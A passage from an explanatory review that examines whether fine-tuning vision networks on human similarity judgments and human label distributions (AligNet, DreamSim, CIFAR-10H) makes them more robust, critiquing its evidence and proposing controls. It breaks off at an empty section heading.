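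A network's gain seems to depend on its earlier training data as well as its original accuracy. On the ImageNet test sets, the networks that had already trained on ImageNet gained least, even though they include the plain classifiers, which gained a great deal on BREEDS. This is probably because CapPa and SigLIP had learned from other image collections, so AligNet gave them their first concentrated training on ImageNet photographs, which alone could make ImageNet's classes easier to read out. Among the three ImageNet classifiers, which had all trained on the same photographs, the larger ones gained more on these sets too.

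### Is AligNet as good as methods designed for robustness?

Muttenthaler and colleagues say AligNet's improvements are comparable to those of the best methods designed for robustness. They base this on a table that combines their own results with figures for other methods from the survey by Liu and colleagues. All the networks are mid-sized vision transformers.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
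|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 75.7 | 61.6 | 11.3 | 32.8 | 34.3 |
| Adversarial training | 73.4 | 60.4 | 8.8 | 50.7 | 36.6 |
| Masked autoencoder | 83.6 | 73.1 | 37.4 | 49.8 | 49.4 |
| CLIP | 68.4 | 61.9 | 50.0 | 77.7 | 29.3 |
| Ordinary classifier + AligNet | 77.6 | 65.4 | 15.2 | 40.2 | 72.3 |
| SigLIP + AligNet | 82.8 | 73.3 | 37.0 | 81.4 | 74.8 |

(A masked autoencoder first learns to fill in hidden parts of images.)

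AligNet can't have raised an ordinary classifier from 34.3 to 72.3, although the last column seems to show that it did. The average gain on ImageNet-C was 1.8 points. If one network had gained 38, others would have had to lose heavily, and the paper mentions only slight losses.

Part of the explanation is that the survey's figures for ImageNet-C are not accuracies. Liu and colleagues divide a network's error rate on each of the 15 corruptions by that of AlexNet and subtract the average of these ratios from one:

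$$1 - \text{mCE} = 1 - \frac{1}{15}\sum_{j=1}^{15}\frac{E_j}{E_j^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

AlexNet scores zero on this scale. If AlexNet misclassified 80% of the pictures for every corruption, a network with a score of 34.3% would make 65.7% as many errors, giving it an error rate of 52.6% and an accuracy of 47.4%.

If AligNet's 72.3 is a plain accuracy, the difference in units explains only about a third of the jump, leaving 25 points unexplained. The figure is also suspiciously close to the same network's 77.6% on undamaged photographs. It would mean that the corruptions lower accuracy by only about five points, compared with about 28 for the ordinary classifier. AligNet's figure may leave out the most severe corruptions, or the two ordinary classifiers may differ, since Muttenthaler and colleagues trained their own. Whatever the cause, the column can't be used to compare methods.

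AligNet's results in the other columns are mixed. On ImageNet-A, SigLIP with AligNet scores 37.0%, about the same as the masked autoencoder and 13 points below CLIP. CLIP's figures may come from matching photographs to class names, without a readout trained on ImageNet, so this comparison may not be like for like either. The table also omits one of the survey's strongest results for this architecture. The ViT-B pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet scores 44.5% on ImageNet-A without using any human similarity judgments.

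SigLIP with AligNet has the highest score on ImageNet-R, at 81.4. But fine-tuning made SigLIP slightly worse on renditions, so the original network, which is not in the table, should score a little higher. The high score comes from SigLIP's original training.

Muttenthaler and colleagues single out adversarial training as performing about as well as AligNet. For natural shifts, this is a low standard, because Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training lowers accuracy on most of the kinds they tested. On ImageNet-A, ViT-B did worse with adversarial training than with ordinary training. Adversarial training does help with renditions, where it beats the ordinary classifier with AligNet by more than ten points. But according to the survey, the more humanlike, shape-based features it produces generalize poorly to real-world shifts.

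Comparisons of the same network before and after fine-tuning are much sounder evidence than this table because they use the same readout, test images and scoring. They support the more modest claim that AligNet usually adds a few points, with the largest gains on ImageNet-A and BREEDS.

### What nobody has tested yet

Muttenthaler and colleagues did not test adversarial perturbations. The "adversarial examples" on which their supplement reports better results are the unmodified photographs of ImageNet-A. Those gains give no reason to expect resistance to perturbations, since Liu and colleagues found that, within a given architecture, networks that are more robust to adversarial perturbations tend to be less robust to natural shifts. The robust networks that Reznik and colleagues tested did not categorize images as people do, and a network that agrees with people may likewise not withstand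 an attack, so its resistance needs to be tested directly.

All the results for AligNet under shift come from the team that developed it. The fine-tuned networks are public, but as of December 2026 there seems to be no published independent test of their accuracy on any kind of shifted image. Other studies of the networks measured different things. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* compared nine of them with their original versions using human odd-one-out choices and activity in the macaque visual cortex. Born and colleagues, some of whom also worked on AligNet, measured only how well the networks predicted human choices.

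Newer work on humanlike representations has the same gap. In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) brought networks closer to people without using human judgments. They trained a model on thousands of small learning tasks, each based on a concept such as "small animals" or "fabric items" that an automatic method had found in CLIP. In each task, the model had to work out the concept from a short sequence of images. As a by-product, it learned a linear transformation of the representations of four frozen networks, including SigLIP2 and DINOv3. For all four, the transformed representations predicted the THINGS choices better than the originals.

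Demircan and colleagues evaluated their transformed representations on five sets of behavioural and brain data, none of which measures accuracy under shift. Testing these representations on BREEDS and ImageNet-A would show whether networks also become more robust when a different method makes them more humanlike.

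## How much of the gain comes from the human judgments?

AligNet changes several things about a network's training at once. The student trains on more ImageNet photographs, copies a stronger network, and learns from triplets that always contain two similar images. The THINGS participants' choices affect the student only through the teacher's linear correction. Comparing a network before and after fine-tuning can't show which of these changes helped. To find out, an experiment has to vary one and keep the others the same.

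| Possible source of the gain | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a strong teacher | Use a weaker teacher | Photographs, triplets, human correction |
| More training on ImageNet photographs | Use labels that contain nothing new to the student | Photographs, triplets, amount of training |
| Triplets that reveal categories | Draw the triplets at random | Photographs, teacher, human correction |
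| The human choices | Remove the correction, or fit it to other data | Photographs, teacher, way of drawing triplets |

Muttenthaler and colleagues removed the correction and changed how they drew the triplets. They don't report results with a weaker teacher or with uninformative labels, so the effect of copying SigLIP is hard to separate from the effect of seeing more ImageNet photographs.

### Removing the human correction

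For the main control, Muttenthaler and colleagues built a second training set, UnAligNet, from the same SigLIP teacher without the correction, so the human choices from THINGS didn't influence its clusters or labels. Students trained on UnAligNet still copied a large image/text network and learned from cluster-based triplets of ImageNet photographs.

The team compared the two training sets on one-shot learning, using 10 networks and 11 image datasets. Most of the improvement over the original networks remained without the correction, and the team attributes the improvement "in large part" to the teacher and the distillation method. Training with the corrected teacher gave better results in 80 of the 110 comparisons, usually by a small margin.

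If the correction made no difference, it would win about 55 comparisons, and 80 wins would be very unlikely. The comparisons aren't independent, because each network appears 11 times and each dataset 10 times, but an analysis of variance that allowed for repeated measurements also found a significant difference (p < 0.01). The human choices therefore seem to help with one-shot learning, but they account for the smaller part of the gain.

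Even this small advantage may not come entirely from what people chose. The correction also sets the scale of the teacher's similarities, because it is fitted so that they reproduce human probabilities at a temperature of 1. Without the correction, the same temperature could produce labels that are too vague or too certain. The paper mentions no separate temperature for the uncorrected teacher. Tuning one would show whether the corrected teacher does better because of the information in people's choices or because of the scale of its similarities.

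The uncorrected teacher also reflects human knowledge, since SigLIP learned from captions that people wrote. The control measures what the THINGS choices add to that knowledge.

The same control shows how much the correction contributes to agreement with people. These are averages over the seven main students:

| Odd-one-out test | Original networks | Uncorrected teacher | Corrected teacher | Share of the gain without correction |
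|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 41.5% | 48.2% | 61.1% | 34% |
| Coarse-grained | 44.5% | 54.7% | 67.5% | 45% |
| Fine-grained | 51.6% | 57.6% | 60.7% | 65% |
| Class-boundary | 86.7% | 91.4% | 93.8% | 67% |

The human choices matter most for broad categories, which random THINGS triplets mainly test. About two thirds of the fine-grained gain occurs without the human choices. This helps explain why the students improved on fine-grained triplets even though the THINGS choices contain little information about small differences. For ViT-S, the two teachers produced almost the same fine-grained score, 58.8% and 58.9%.

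DINOv2 is an exception, because its whole improvement on broad categories depends on the human choices. It was already more humanlike than SigLIP on these categories, and copying the uncorrected SigLIP teacher lowered its coarse-grained score from 57.4% to 49.4%. Copying the corrected teacher instead raised the score to 68.6%.

### What the correction changes within a category

The two teachers also had very different effects on how ViT-B arranges photographs. The table gives the average change in relative distance, in standard deviations. A negative number means the photographs moved closer together.

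| Relationship between two photographs | Uncorrected teacher | Corrected teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Same specific category | +1.78 | −1.73 |
| Same basic category | +1.45 | −1.51 |
| Same broad category | −0.83 | −0.75 |
| Different broad categories | −0.10 | +0.40 |

Both teachers moved members of the same broad category closer together. But the uncorrected teacher moved images of two golden retrievers apart, while the corrected one moved them closer. So the tighter grouping within narrow categories seems to come from the human correction and not from SigLIP's own arrangement. That grouping can't be the main reason one-shot learning improved in general, because most of the gain remained with the uncorrected teacher.

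Surprisingly, people's choices about broad categories also affect how the model compares two photographs of the same breed. To see what had changed, the researchers looked for same-category pairs on which the corrected and uncorrected versions of ViT-B disagreed most. These included photographs of golf carts, red pandas and tape players that the uncorrected version placed far apart and that differed in style, sharpness or whether they were in colour. Such differences rarely help predict which THINGS object people will reject, so the correction probably gives them less weight.

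The team then asked 49 people to rate the similarity of 200 pairs of images on a scale from 1 to 5. Both images in each pair came from the same ImageNet category. The AligNet version gave half of the pairs much higher similarities than the UnAligNet version did, and the other half much lower ones. Every participant rated the first half higher on average. Across all the pairs, the ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with AligNet's similarities and −0.12 with UnAligNet's, although the second figure was not statistically significant.

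This is good evidence that the correction changes what the network treats as similar. But people were told to judge meaning and ignore superficial visual features, which favours a network whose similarities also depend on meaning. The pairs were those on which the two versions disagreed most, so the experiment doesn't show how often they differ on ordinary pairs. It also doesn't measure whether either version recognizes images more accurately.

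### Which images appear together

Changing how the triplets are drawn had a much clearer effect on one-shot learning than removing the human correction. The researchers compared three methods:

- **Cluster-based triplets**, the standard method, contain two photographs from one of the teacher's clusters and one from another.
- **Class-based triplets** contain two photographs from one ImageNet class and one from another.
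- **Random triplets** can contain any three photographs, which nearly always come from three different classes.

Cluster-based triplets gave consistently and substantially better results than random ones, and about the same results as class-based ones. Clusters therefore have no advantage over class labels, except that they work for unlabelled photographs. Good results depend on the student often being trained on two similar images alongside a different one.

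The result also shows a limit to what human judgments can do by themselves. They do little for the student model if it is rarely trained on comparisons that reveal finer distinctions. For example, a triplet of a lizard, a truck and a candelabra teaches it almost nothing about telling lizards apart.

This may be one reason fine-tuning directly on the THINGS choices usually made networks worse at one-shot learning on ImageNet. Because the THINGS triplets also differ from AligNet's in other ways, the drop doesn't show that the human choices are harmful. A useful control would keep the 1,854 THINGS photographs, draw triplets from clusters of similar objects, and label them with VICE's estimated probabilities. If that worked, the teacher and its ten million extra triplets would matter less than they seem to.

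The sampling experiments also don't test class labels without the teacher. In the class-based triplets, the labels determine which photographs appear together, but the corrected teacher still supplies the probabilities. Taking the answers from the labels as well would show what category membership can achieve on its own.

### Deliberately wrong answers

The gLocal transform, which corrects a frozen network, allows a cleaner test of the human choices because there is no stronger network to copy. Fitting the transform without the choices produced no benefit. Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted it to wrong choices, using the same settings. For every THINGS triplet, they randomly picked one of the two images the person had not chosen and labeled it the odd one out.

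For all the CLIP models, a transform fitted to a large set of triplets with wrong answers performed slightly worse than the original representations and much worse than the normal gLocal transform. The paper's discussion describes the outcome a little differently, as either no change or a substantial loss. In both accounts, the transform didn't help. The researchers conclude that the normal transform's benefit most likely comes from information about global similarity.

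That is a reasonable conclusion about CLIP, but the control can't show that *human* similarity is especially useful. Wrong answers of this kind are not neutral. If people choose an image with probability $p$, the altered data choose it with probability

$$q = \frac{1-p}{2}$$

Suppose 90% of people choose the candelabra over the cat and dog, with 5% choosing each animal. In the altered data, the candelabra is the odd one out only 5% of the time and each animal 47.5% of the time. Measured from chance, this gives

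$$q - \tfrac{1}{3} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(p - \tfrac{1}{3}\right)$$

which means that the altered data contain the human preferences in reverse, at half strength. They teach the network that a cat and a dog are unlikely to be the closest pair. Hardly any useful classification task follows such a rule, so we should expect it to do harm.

Training on the reversed answers might also change nothing. The transform can bring all three probabilities near one third by shrinking every representation by the same factor. This fits those answers better than the original similarities do, incurs no penalty, and leaves the cosine similarities unchanged, so the control would then be equivalent to the original network.

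A stronger control would use answers that are consistent and sensible but not based on human similarity judgments. One set could follow a biological and functional classification of the objects, and another could follow their colours. If the classification worked as well as the human choices in the THINGS dataset, the benefit would come from orderly broad categories, whatever their source.

### The robustness tests lack the main control

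Muttenthaler and colleagues report how the uncorrected teacher affects one-shot accuracy, agreement with people and the arrangement of representations. They do not appear to report its effect on BREEDS or any of the ImageNet test sets, including ImageNet-A. This is the most important gap in the evidence that human judgments make networks more robust, because most of the one-shot gain came without the correction, and the same could be true of the robustness gains.

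The other explanations are strongest for ImageNet-A. CapPa, which seems to have gained most there, could have benefited from its first training on ImageNet photographs, from SigLIP's knowledge or from both. The photographs alone are unlikely to explain the improvements in few-shot learning, because most of those improvements remained with 100 times fewer images. But the researchers varied the number of images only for few-shot learning, and that number may affect ImageNet-A results differently.

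Muttenthaler and colleagues offer some indirect evidence for BREEDS. The teacher itself improved after training on its own corrected labels. It had no stronger network to copy, so they call this "suggestive evidence" that the human part of the data matters more than the teacher part.

The argument rules out the explanation that the gains come only from copying a better network, but the triplets themselves could still have an effect. Training repeatedly on pairs from the same cluster could make the teacher's existing categories more compact, which would help on BREEDS even if no human choices had influenced the clusters. Fine-tuning the teacher on its own uncorrected labels would test this. Another simple test would be to apply the linear correction to the teacher without fine-tuning and measure its accuracy on BREEDS.

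The ViT-B trained from random weights doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the human judgments either. After a million training steps with 1,024 triplets each, or about 100 passes through the AligNet data, it almost matched the pretrained students on BREEDS, though not on one-shot learning. The triplets clearly contain nearly everything needed for BREEDS, but they combine the clusters, SigLIP's knowledge and the human correction, and this network learned from all three together.

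In ViT-B's representations, the uncorrected teacher moved photographs from the same broad category closer together by about as much as the corrected teacher did, so it might produce a good part of the gain on Entity-13, whose superclasses are very broad. But it pushed photographs from the same basic category apart, so the human correction could matter more on Living-17, which has narrower superclasses such as "ape" and "bear". These are only guesses about what the missing control would show, since average distances don't determine how well a linear probe separates classes.

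### BREEDS rewards the categories that the triplets teach

Another difficulty is that the BREEDS tests and the human judgments group objects in much the same way. The BREEDS superclasses are based on WordNet, a hierarchy built by people. Entity-13 takes its superclasses from three steps below the top of the hierarchy, and Entity-30 from four. Random THINGS triplets also mostly test broad groups like these.

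Muttenthaler and colleagues explain that the broad categories in AligNet influence both the clusters and the probabilities that the student model learns. The student is then tested on whether an unfamiliar mammal belongs with other mammals. An improvement shows that the student has learned the categories and can apply them to photographs, but not that humanlike representations are better for unfamiliar images in general.

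The gain can still be useful despite the overlap, because people usually want networks to apply human categories, and a network that has learned them will probably need fewer labelled examples. But its usefulness depends on the task. Suppose the classes were "things found in a kitchen" and "things found in a garage". A good classifier would have to group a kettle with an apple and a bicycle with a tin of paint. Alignment that pulls foods together and away from manufactured objects might make this harder. Testing on a version of BREEDS with superclasses that cut across the WordNet hierarchy would show how far the benefit extends.

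ImageNet-A overlaps less with the training because models must identify specific classes, such as a dragonfly, instead of broad groups. It is therefore the better test of whether human similarity judgments improve recognition more generally, which is another reason to run the uncorrected-teacher control on it.

### Would hierarchy labels do as well?

If the gain comes from learning sensible broad categories, a network could learn them from a hierarchy without any odd-one-out choices. *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks helps in Subpopulation Shift* tested this with a ResNet-18 on three of the BREEDS sets. The researchers attached classifiers at several depths of the network. For a photograph of a dog, the correct output might be "mammal" for the first classifier, "carnivore" for the next and "dog" for the last.

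The deeper classifiers learn from a photograph only when the earlier ones have classified it correctly. At level $l$ of the hierarchy, the loss is

$$L_l = \text{CE}(F_l(x),\,y_l)\cdot V_l$$

where CE is the usual classification loss, $F_l(x)$ is the prediction and $y_l$ is the correct label. $V_l$ is 1 if all the earlier predictions were right and 0 otherwise. If the first classifier calls the dog a reptile, training corrects that mistake before it works on the finer distinction.

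| BREEDS set | New subclasses, ordinary labels | New subclasses, hierarchy labels | Familiar subclasses, ordinary → hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 57.0% | 60.5% | 92.3 → 93.2% |
| Nonliving-26 | 42.1% | 42.9% | 88.3 → 87.4% |
| Entity-30 | 49.6% | 50.3% | 88.0 → 88.0% |

The gain on Living-17 is much larger for new subclasses than for familiar ones, so the hierarchy seems to help specifically with the shift. The gain also appeared on two other selections of test animals, where it was about three points. On Nonliving-26 and Entity-30, the improvements are less than one point. Each figure is an average of only three to five training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

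The hierarchy labels also made mistakes less severe. The researchers counted the steps in the hierarchy between the right answer and the network's answer, scoring a correct answer as zero. On Living-17, the average fell by about 11%. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the hierarchy, because the new network also had extra classifiers and a different training procedure. An older method that used the same hierarchy reached 58.8% on Living-17, about halfway between the other two results. Training with a scrambled hierarchy would show how much the extra classifiers contribute alone.

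The experiments differ too much to compare these gains with the larger ones some networks got from AligNet. The ResNet-18 was small and was trained from scratch, without images of the test subclasses. The AligNet students were larger vision transformers, most of them pretrained, and their triplets included photographs of the test subclasses.

Other evidence suggests that labels can supply much of the humanlike arrangement. Mehta and Bonner trained networks on eight broad classes, without any similarity judgments, and these networks agreed with people on THINGS better than the pretrained networks used for comparison. But agreement with people doesn't establish robustness, so a fair comparison would have to measure both.

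Researchers could make that comparison by keeping AligNet's photographs, triplets and students but calculating the probabilities from WordNet. Suppose two lizards are two steps apart in the hierarchy, a lizard and a dog are six apart, and a lizard and a truck are 14 apart. If similarity is minus half the number of steps, the softmax function gives the dog a probability of 0.79 of being the odd one out beside two lizards, and the truck 0.995. Such labels would teach a student that lizards are closer to dogs than to trucks, as AligNet's labels do. If the students then gained as much on BREEDS and ImageNet-A, the human choices would not be necessary for the improvement. If they gained less, it would probably be because AligNet's labels also reflect how similar individual photographs are, and researchers could use the uncorrected teacher to find out how much of that comes from SigLIP.

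## Do other kinds of human judgment help as well?

The gLocal transform and AligNet both rely on the THINGS choices, which mostly show how people group broad categories. People can also judge which of two cat pictures looks more like a third, which of two damaged copies is closer to the original, or whether a tiny, blurry picture shows a cat or a dog. Researchers have trained networks on each of these judgments, and whether the training helps depends heavily on the task.

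### Pictures of the same thing that look different

Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, collected judgments on pictures that share a subject but differ in pose, viewpoint, colour, layout or the number of objects. They call these mid-level differences, because they lie between damage to the pixels and a change of category. They built the dataset, NIGHTS, in three steps:

1. They gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the same short prompt, such as "An image of a cat", to make three pictures, one of which served as the reference. They made 100,000 such triplets.
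2. Crowdsourced workers chose which of the other two pictures was more like the reference.
3. Over ten rounds of voting, the team dropped every triplet on which anyone disagreed. It kept those with at least six votes, all for the same picture.

This left 20,019 triplets with about seven votes each. Because the voters were unanimous, a network could in principle score close to 100% on NIGHTS, whereas the ceiling on THINGS is about 67%. But NIGHTS contains no information about the pictures people disagree about.

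The researchers fine-tuned networks to place the chosen picture closer to the reference than the rejected one. If $d$ is the cosine distance to the reference, the loss for a triplet is

$$L = \max\big(0,\; 0.05 - (d_{\text{rejected}} - d_{\text{chosen}})\big)$$

If the chosen picture is at distance 0.30 and the rejected one at 0.32, the loss is 0.03, so training pushes the two distances apart. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect.

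The team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to avoid changing billions of weights with so little data. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. It adjusted less than 1% of each network's parameters and worked better than full fine-tuning. The table shows how often each network agreed with people on new NIGHTS triplets, where guessing would give 50%.

| Network | Before | After |
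|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 83.1% | 93.9% |
| OpenCLIP (a public version of CLIP) | 87.6% | 95.5% |
| DINOv1 | 90.1% | 94.6% |
| All three combined | 90.8% | 96.2% |

The fine-tuned combination is the similarity metric DreamSim. Training on NIGHTS also made most networks agree more with human judgments of small distortions but less with human judgments on THINGS.

Fu and colleagues also tested recognition on ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to differ from ImageNet. They labelled each test picture using the labels of its most similar neighbours. DreamSim reached 30.9% accuracy and OpenCLIP 22.5%. The difference doesn't establish that fine-tuning improved robustness, because DreamSim combines three networks and the comparison leaves out the same combination before fine-tuning. The neighbours also came from ObjectNet, so the classifier faced no shift between its labelled examples and the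 test pictures.

### Better at finding and counting, worse at classifying

Sundaram and colleagues (2024) tested whether NIGHTS makes representations more useful in general. As *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) notes, their fine-tuned networks did better at counting objects, finding particular items and segmentation (dividing a picture into labelled regions). They did worse at ordinary classification. The table gives results on four of the tests before and after fine-tuning.

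| Network | Finding the same garment | Counting error | Pet breeds | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv1 | 8.0 → 11.7% | 1.25 → 1.08 | 93.1 → 91.0% | 74.8 → 69.7% |
| DINOv2 | 6.0 → 9.0% | 1.18 → 0.84 | 95.9 → 89.7% | 81.9 → 77.0% |
| CLIP | 4.6 → 8.6% | 1.09 → 0.81 | 87.6 → 85.5% | 80.6 → 78.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 14.9 → 16.9% | 0.97 → 0.80 | 90.4 → 83.7% | 82.3 → 76.6% |
| DINOv1, CLIP and OpenCLIP combined | 13.5 → 23.4% | 1.10 → 0.83 | 94.4 → 91.9% | 83.9 → 82.5% |

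In the garment test, a network has to match a customer's snapshot to a shop's photograph of the same item, despite changes in lighting, background and pose. All six models improved, including SynCLR, which is not in the table. In the counting tests, the researchers estimated the number of objects in a picture from its nearest neighbours. The error fell in 35 of 36 comparisons.

The losses in classification were almost as consistent. Accuracy fell in 35 of 42 comparisons across seven sets of natural images, including all 30 on pet breeds, flowers, textures, scenes and CIFAR-100. The main exception was reading house numbers, which improved for five of the six models.

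The NIGHTS judgments can explain both results. When every picture in a triplet shows a dog, people's choices depend on pose, colour or the number of dogs. Training on these choices makes a network more sensitive to such differences, which helps it count objects or find a particular coat. But a beagle and a basset hound in the same pose look alike by this standard, even though a breed classifier has to tell them apart.

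The drop is more informative because these classifiers had full training sets rather than a few examples. With plenty of examples, a linear classifier can compensate for poorly arranged features as long as they still contain the information it needs. Consistently lower accuracy suggests that fine-tuning removed some of that information or made it harder to extract.

Fine-tuning did improve classification in one setting. The researchers used each network to find the three labelled pictures most similar to a test picture, then gave these to a vision-language model as examples. The model answered more accurately when the fine-tuned networks chose the examples, even for medical images and scenes from computer games. So fine-tuning can make a representation better for finding useful examples even when it makes it worse as the input to a classifier.

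Results for segmentation and depth estimation (predicting how far away each part of a scene is) depended more on the network. DINOv1 improved on every segmentation measure, but DINOv2 improved on only six of ten. The closest thing to a robustness test was training a depth predictor on one dataset, NYUv2, and testing it on another, 4D Light Field. DINOv1 improved on all six measures of accuracy and DINOv2 on three. The gains were small, and DINOv1's typical error fell by less than 2%. Sundaram and colleagues did not test robustness to corruptions, natural adversarial examples or perturbations.

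### Do the human choices matter, or just the extra training?

To find out, Sundaram and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with 13,900 triplets from each of four sources:

- **NIGHTS** gave the best results for counting, finding garments, segmentation and depth.
- **THINGS** made counting and garment search worse overall.
- **BAPPS**, a dataset of small distortions, had little effect on either.
- **ImageNet triplets**, with two photographs from one class and one from another, also had little effect. These used class labels instead of similarity judgments.

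On most of the classification sets in this comparison, training on any of the four kinds of triplet made the original network less accurate. ImageNet and BAPPS triplets often lowered accuracy less than NIGHTS triplets did.

The ImageNet result shows that fine-tuning on arbitrary triplets doesn't produce the gains. Exposure to synthetic images probably doesn't explain them either, since SynCLR had already trained on generated images and still improved. But the datasets differ in more than the type of judgment. The NIGHTS sample contains about 41,700 different images, while THINGS has 1,854. Each NIGHTS answer is also based on about seven people's judgments, while a THINGS answer usually comes from one person. The comparison therefore shows that NIGHTS is better training data for these tasks, but not exactly why.

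THINGS judgments may still be useful. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that fine-tuning directly on them usually harmed one-shot learning, which is why AligNet uses them only to correct a teacher model. Nobody seems to have compared NIGHTS with THINGS when both are used to correct a teacher. Another useful control would keep the NIGHTS images but replace the human answers with those of an unmodified network. DINOv1 already agrees with people on 90% of the NIGHTS choices, so any advantage from using human answers would have to come from the other 10%.

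More training on NIGHTS doesn't always help. Garment search improved quickly at first but declined after about 1,000 training steps, though it stayed better than before training.

The stage at which a network learns from the judgments may also matter. In *Beginning With You*, Hu, Wang and Zhao (2025) used NIGHTS to set the starting weights of CLIP's image encoder, then trained it on 15 million captioned images. They report better performance on 29 classification tests and two retrieval tests, without fine-tuning for those tasks. On ImageNet, the advantage appeared after about 15 passes through the data.

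This seems to contradict the drop in classification that Sundaram and colleagues found. The order of training may explain the difference. A network that learns from NIGHTS first can still learn from the captions to separate breeds and flowers, while one that learns from NIGHTS last has no later training to restore the distinctions it loses. The two teams also measured classification differently, since Hu's team did not train a classifier on labelled examples.

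### Judgments of small distortions

In BAPPS, people judge much smaller differences. They see a 64×64-pixel patch of a photograph with two distorted versions of it, and choose the version closer to the original. The distortions include blur, noise and artifacts produced by neural networks. The main part of the dataset has about 188,000 comparisons, with two or three answers each. LPIPS, the best-known metric trained on it, measures the distance between two patches using the internal features of an image classifier.

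Training a network on BAPPS won't necessarily help it classify blurred or noisy pictures. BAPPS records how people judge distortion, and a network that matches those judgments must notice distortion, while a robust classifier has to give the same answer despite it. A person can see at once that a photograph of a lizard is blurred and still call it a lizard, but BAPPS provides little information about the second ability.

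Evidence from larger networks also suggests that a network can improve at vision tasks without agreeing more closely with human judgments. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues point out that data augmentation and regularization, which lowered agreement with people's distortion ratings, are standard ways to improve generalization. Fu and colleagues note that better vision features at first make better similarity metrics, but that this relationship eventually stops holding as networks improve.

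AligNet barely changed BAPPS scores, which Muttenthaler and colleagues took as a sign that it does not seriously harm other kinds of perceptual judgment. The result is consistent with AligNet's small gains on corrupted pictures, although BAPPS doesn't measure whether a network can still name what a corrupted picture shows.

Fine-tuning on NIGHTS had a larger effect. It raised the combined network's correlation with human ratings on TID2013, the older set of distorted photographs, from 0.76 to 0.81. NIGHTS contains no deliberately blurred or noisy pictures, so some of what the network learns from it about colour and shape must carry over to distorted ones. Neither Fu's team nor Sundaram's tested whether the network also classified damaged pictures more accurately.

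### Can a humanlike similarity metric be fooled?

Similarity metrics such as LPIPS and DreamSim are neural networks, and adversarial perturbations can fool them much as they fool classifiers. Suppose a metric puts picture A at distance 0.30 from the reference and picture B at 0.35, and people also judge A to be closer. An attacker can calculate how each pixel of A affects its distance, then make many tiny changes that all increase it. If the distance rises to 0.40, the metric rates B as closer, although A looks unchanged to a person.

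Training on ordinary human choices does little to prevent this. The NIGHTS loss rewards correct rankings of Stable Diffusion pictures, which almost never contain patterns computed to mislead the metric. It also does nothing to widen the gap beyond 0.05, and it doesn't require the ranking to stay the same when someone changes the pixels slightly.

A similarity metric can agree with people on 96% of ordinary triplets and still fail on images altered in ways people can't see. Developers can protect against such changes directly, without better human data. One earlier metric, E-LPIPS, averages its results over many random transformations of the images, so a perturbation has to work on all of them. Other methods train the metric on perturbed images or limit how much its output can change when an image changes slightly.

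### When people disagree about the label

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) used people's labels rather than similarity judgments. It introduced CIFAR-10H, a dataset of 511,400 labels that 2,571 people gave to the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, or about 51 per picture. The pictures are only 32 pixels on each side and belong to ten classes, such as cat, deer and truck.

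People choose a category for each picture from a list rather than comparing it with other pictures, so this is not a similarity judgment. If all 51 people call a clear photograph a cat, their answers don't show whether cats are more like dogs or trucks. The answers provide information about how categories relate only when people confuse them.

Ordinary training treats the official label as certain. With CIFAR-10H, the target is the share of people who chose each class, and the loss for a picture is

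$$L = -\sum_c p_{\text{human}}(c)\,\ln p_{\text{network}}(c)$$

Suppose 60% of people call a picture a cat, 30% a dog and 10% a deer. The table compares two invented networks that would both answer "cat".

| Network's probabilities (cat, dog, deer) | Loss with the label "cat" | Loss with human answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.85 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

The ordinary loss favours the first network, and the human answers favour the second.

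Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of convolutional network with each kind of label and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar pictures. The hardest set, ImageNet-Far, resembles a subpopulation shift because it contains different members of the same broad classes, such as gazelles for "deer" and zebras for "horse". The table gives averages over the eight networks.

| Test set | Accuracy, ordinary labels | Accuracy, human answers | Loss, ordinary → human |
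|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 → 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 → 1.8 |

Training on human answers improved accuracy for every network on every test set. But it barely reduced the drop in accuracy between the two sets in the table, which was 33 points, compared with 34 for training on ordinary labels. The benefit to confidence was clearer. Networks trained on human answers were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right. Their second guesses were also better.

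The networks learned from only 9,000 pictures at a time, while the standard CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000. The extra information about each picture may matter less when there are more pictures. The researchers also compared human answers with other ways of spreading probability over several classes, and concluded that the benefit came from matching human uncertainty.

The results for adversarial perturbations are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Under a simple attack, five of the eight networks were more accurate when trained on human answers. A stronger attack that repeats many small steps reduced accuracy to between 0 and 1% with either kind of label, though human answers may still make networks less confident in their mistakes.

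Research on label smoothing, which spreads a little probability evenly over the wrong classes, also suggests caution. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and Ruan (2020) found that it could leave a CIFAR-10 network with up to 75% accuracy under a common attack. But the protection was unreliable and failed against perturbations computed on a different, ordinarily trained network. Smoothing had apparently made the attack harder to compute without making the network robust. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that when networks also received adversarial training, smoothing changed their accuracy under attack by less than one point. Human answers carry more information than evenly smoothed labels, but networks trained on them need to be tested with equally strong attacks.

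Later evidence supports the result about confidence. In *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026), networks trained on CIFAR-10H's human answers predicted the spread of human answers to other pictures substantially better than networks trained on single labels, with similar accuracy. The experiment needed human answers for its test pictures, so it used ordinary CIFAR-10 images and did not repeat the earlier tests on shifted or perturbed ones. The original robustness gains still need independent replication with larger training sets and current networks.

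### Similarity that changes with context

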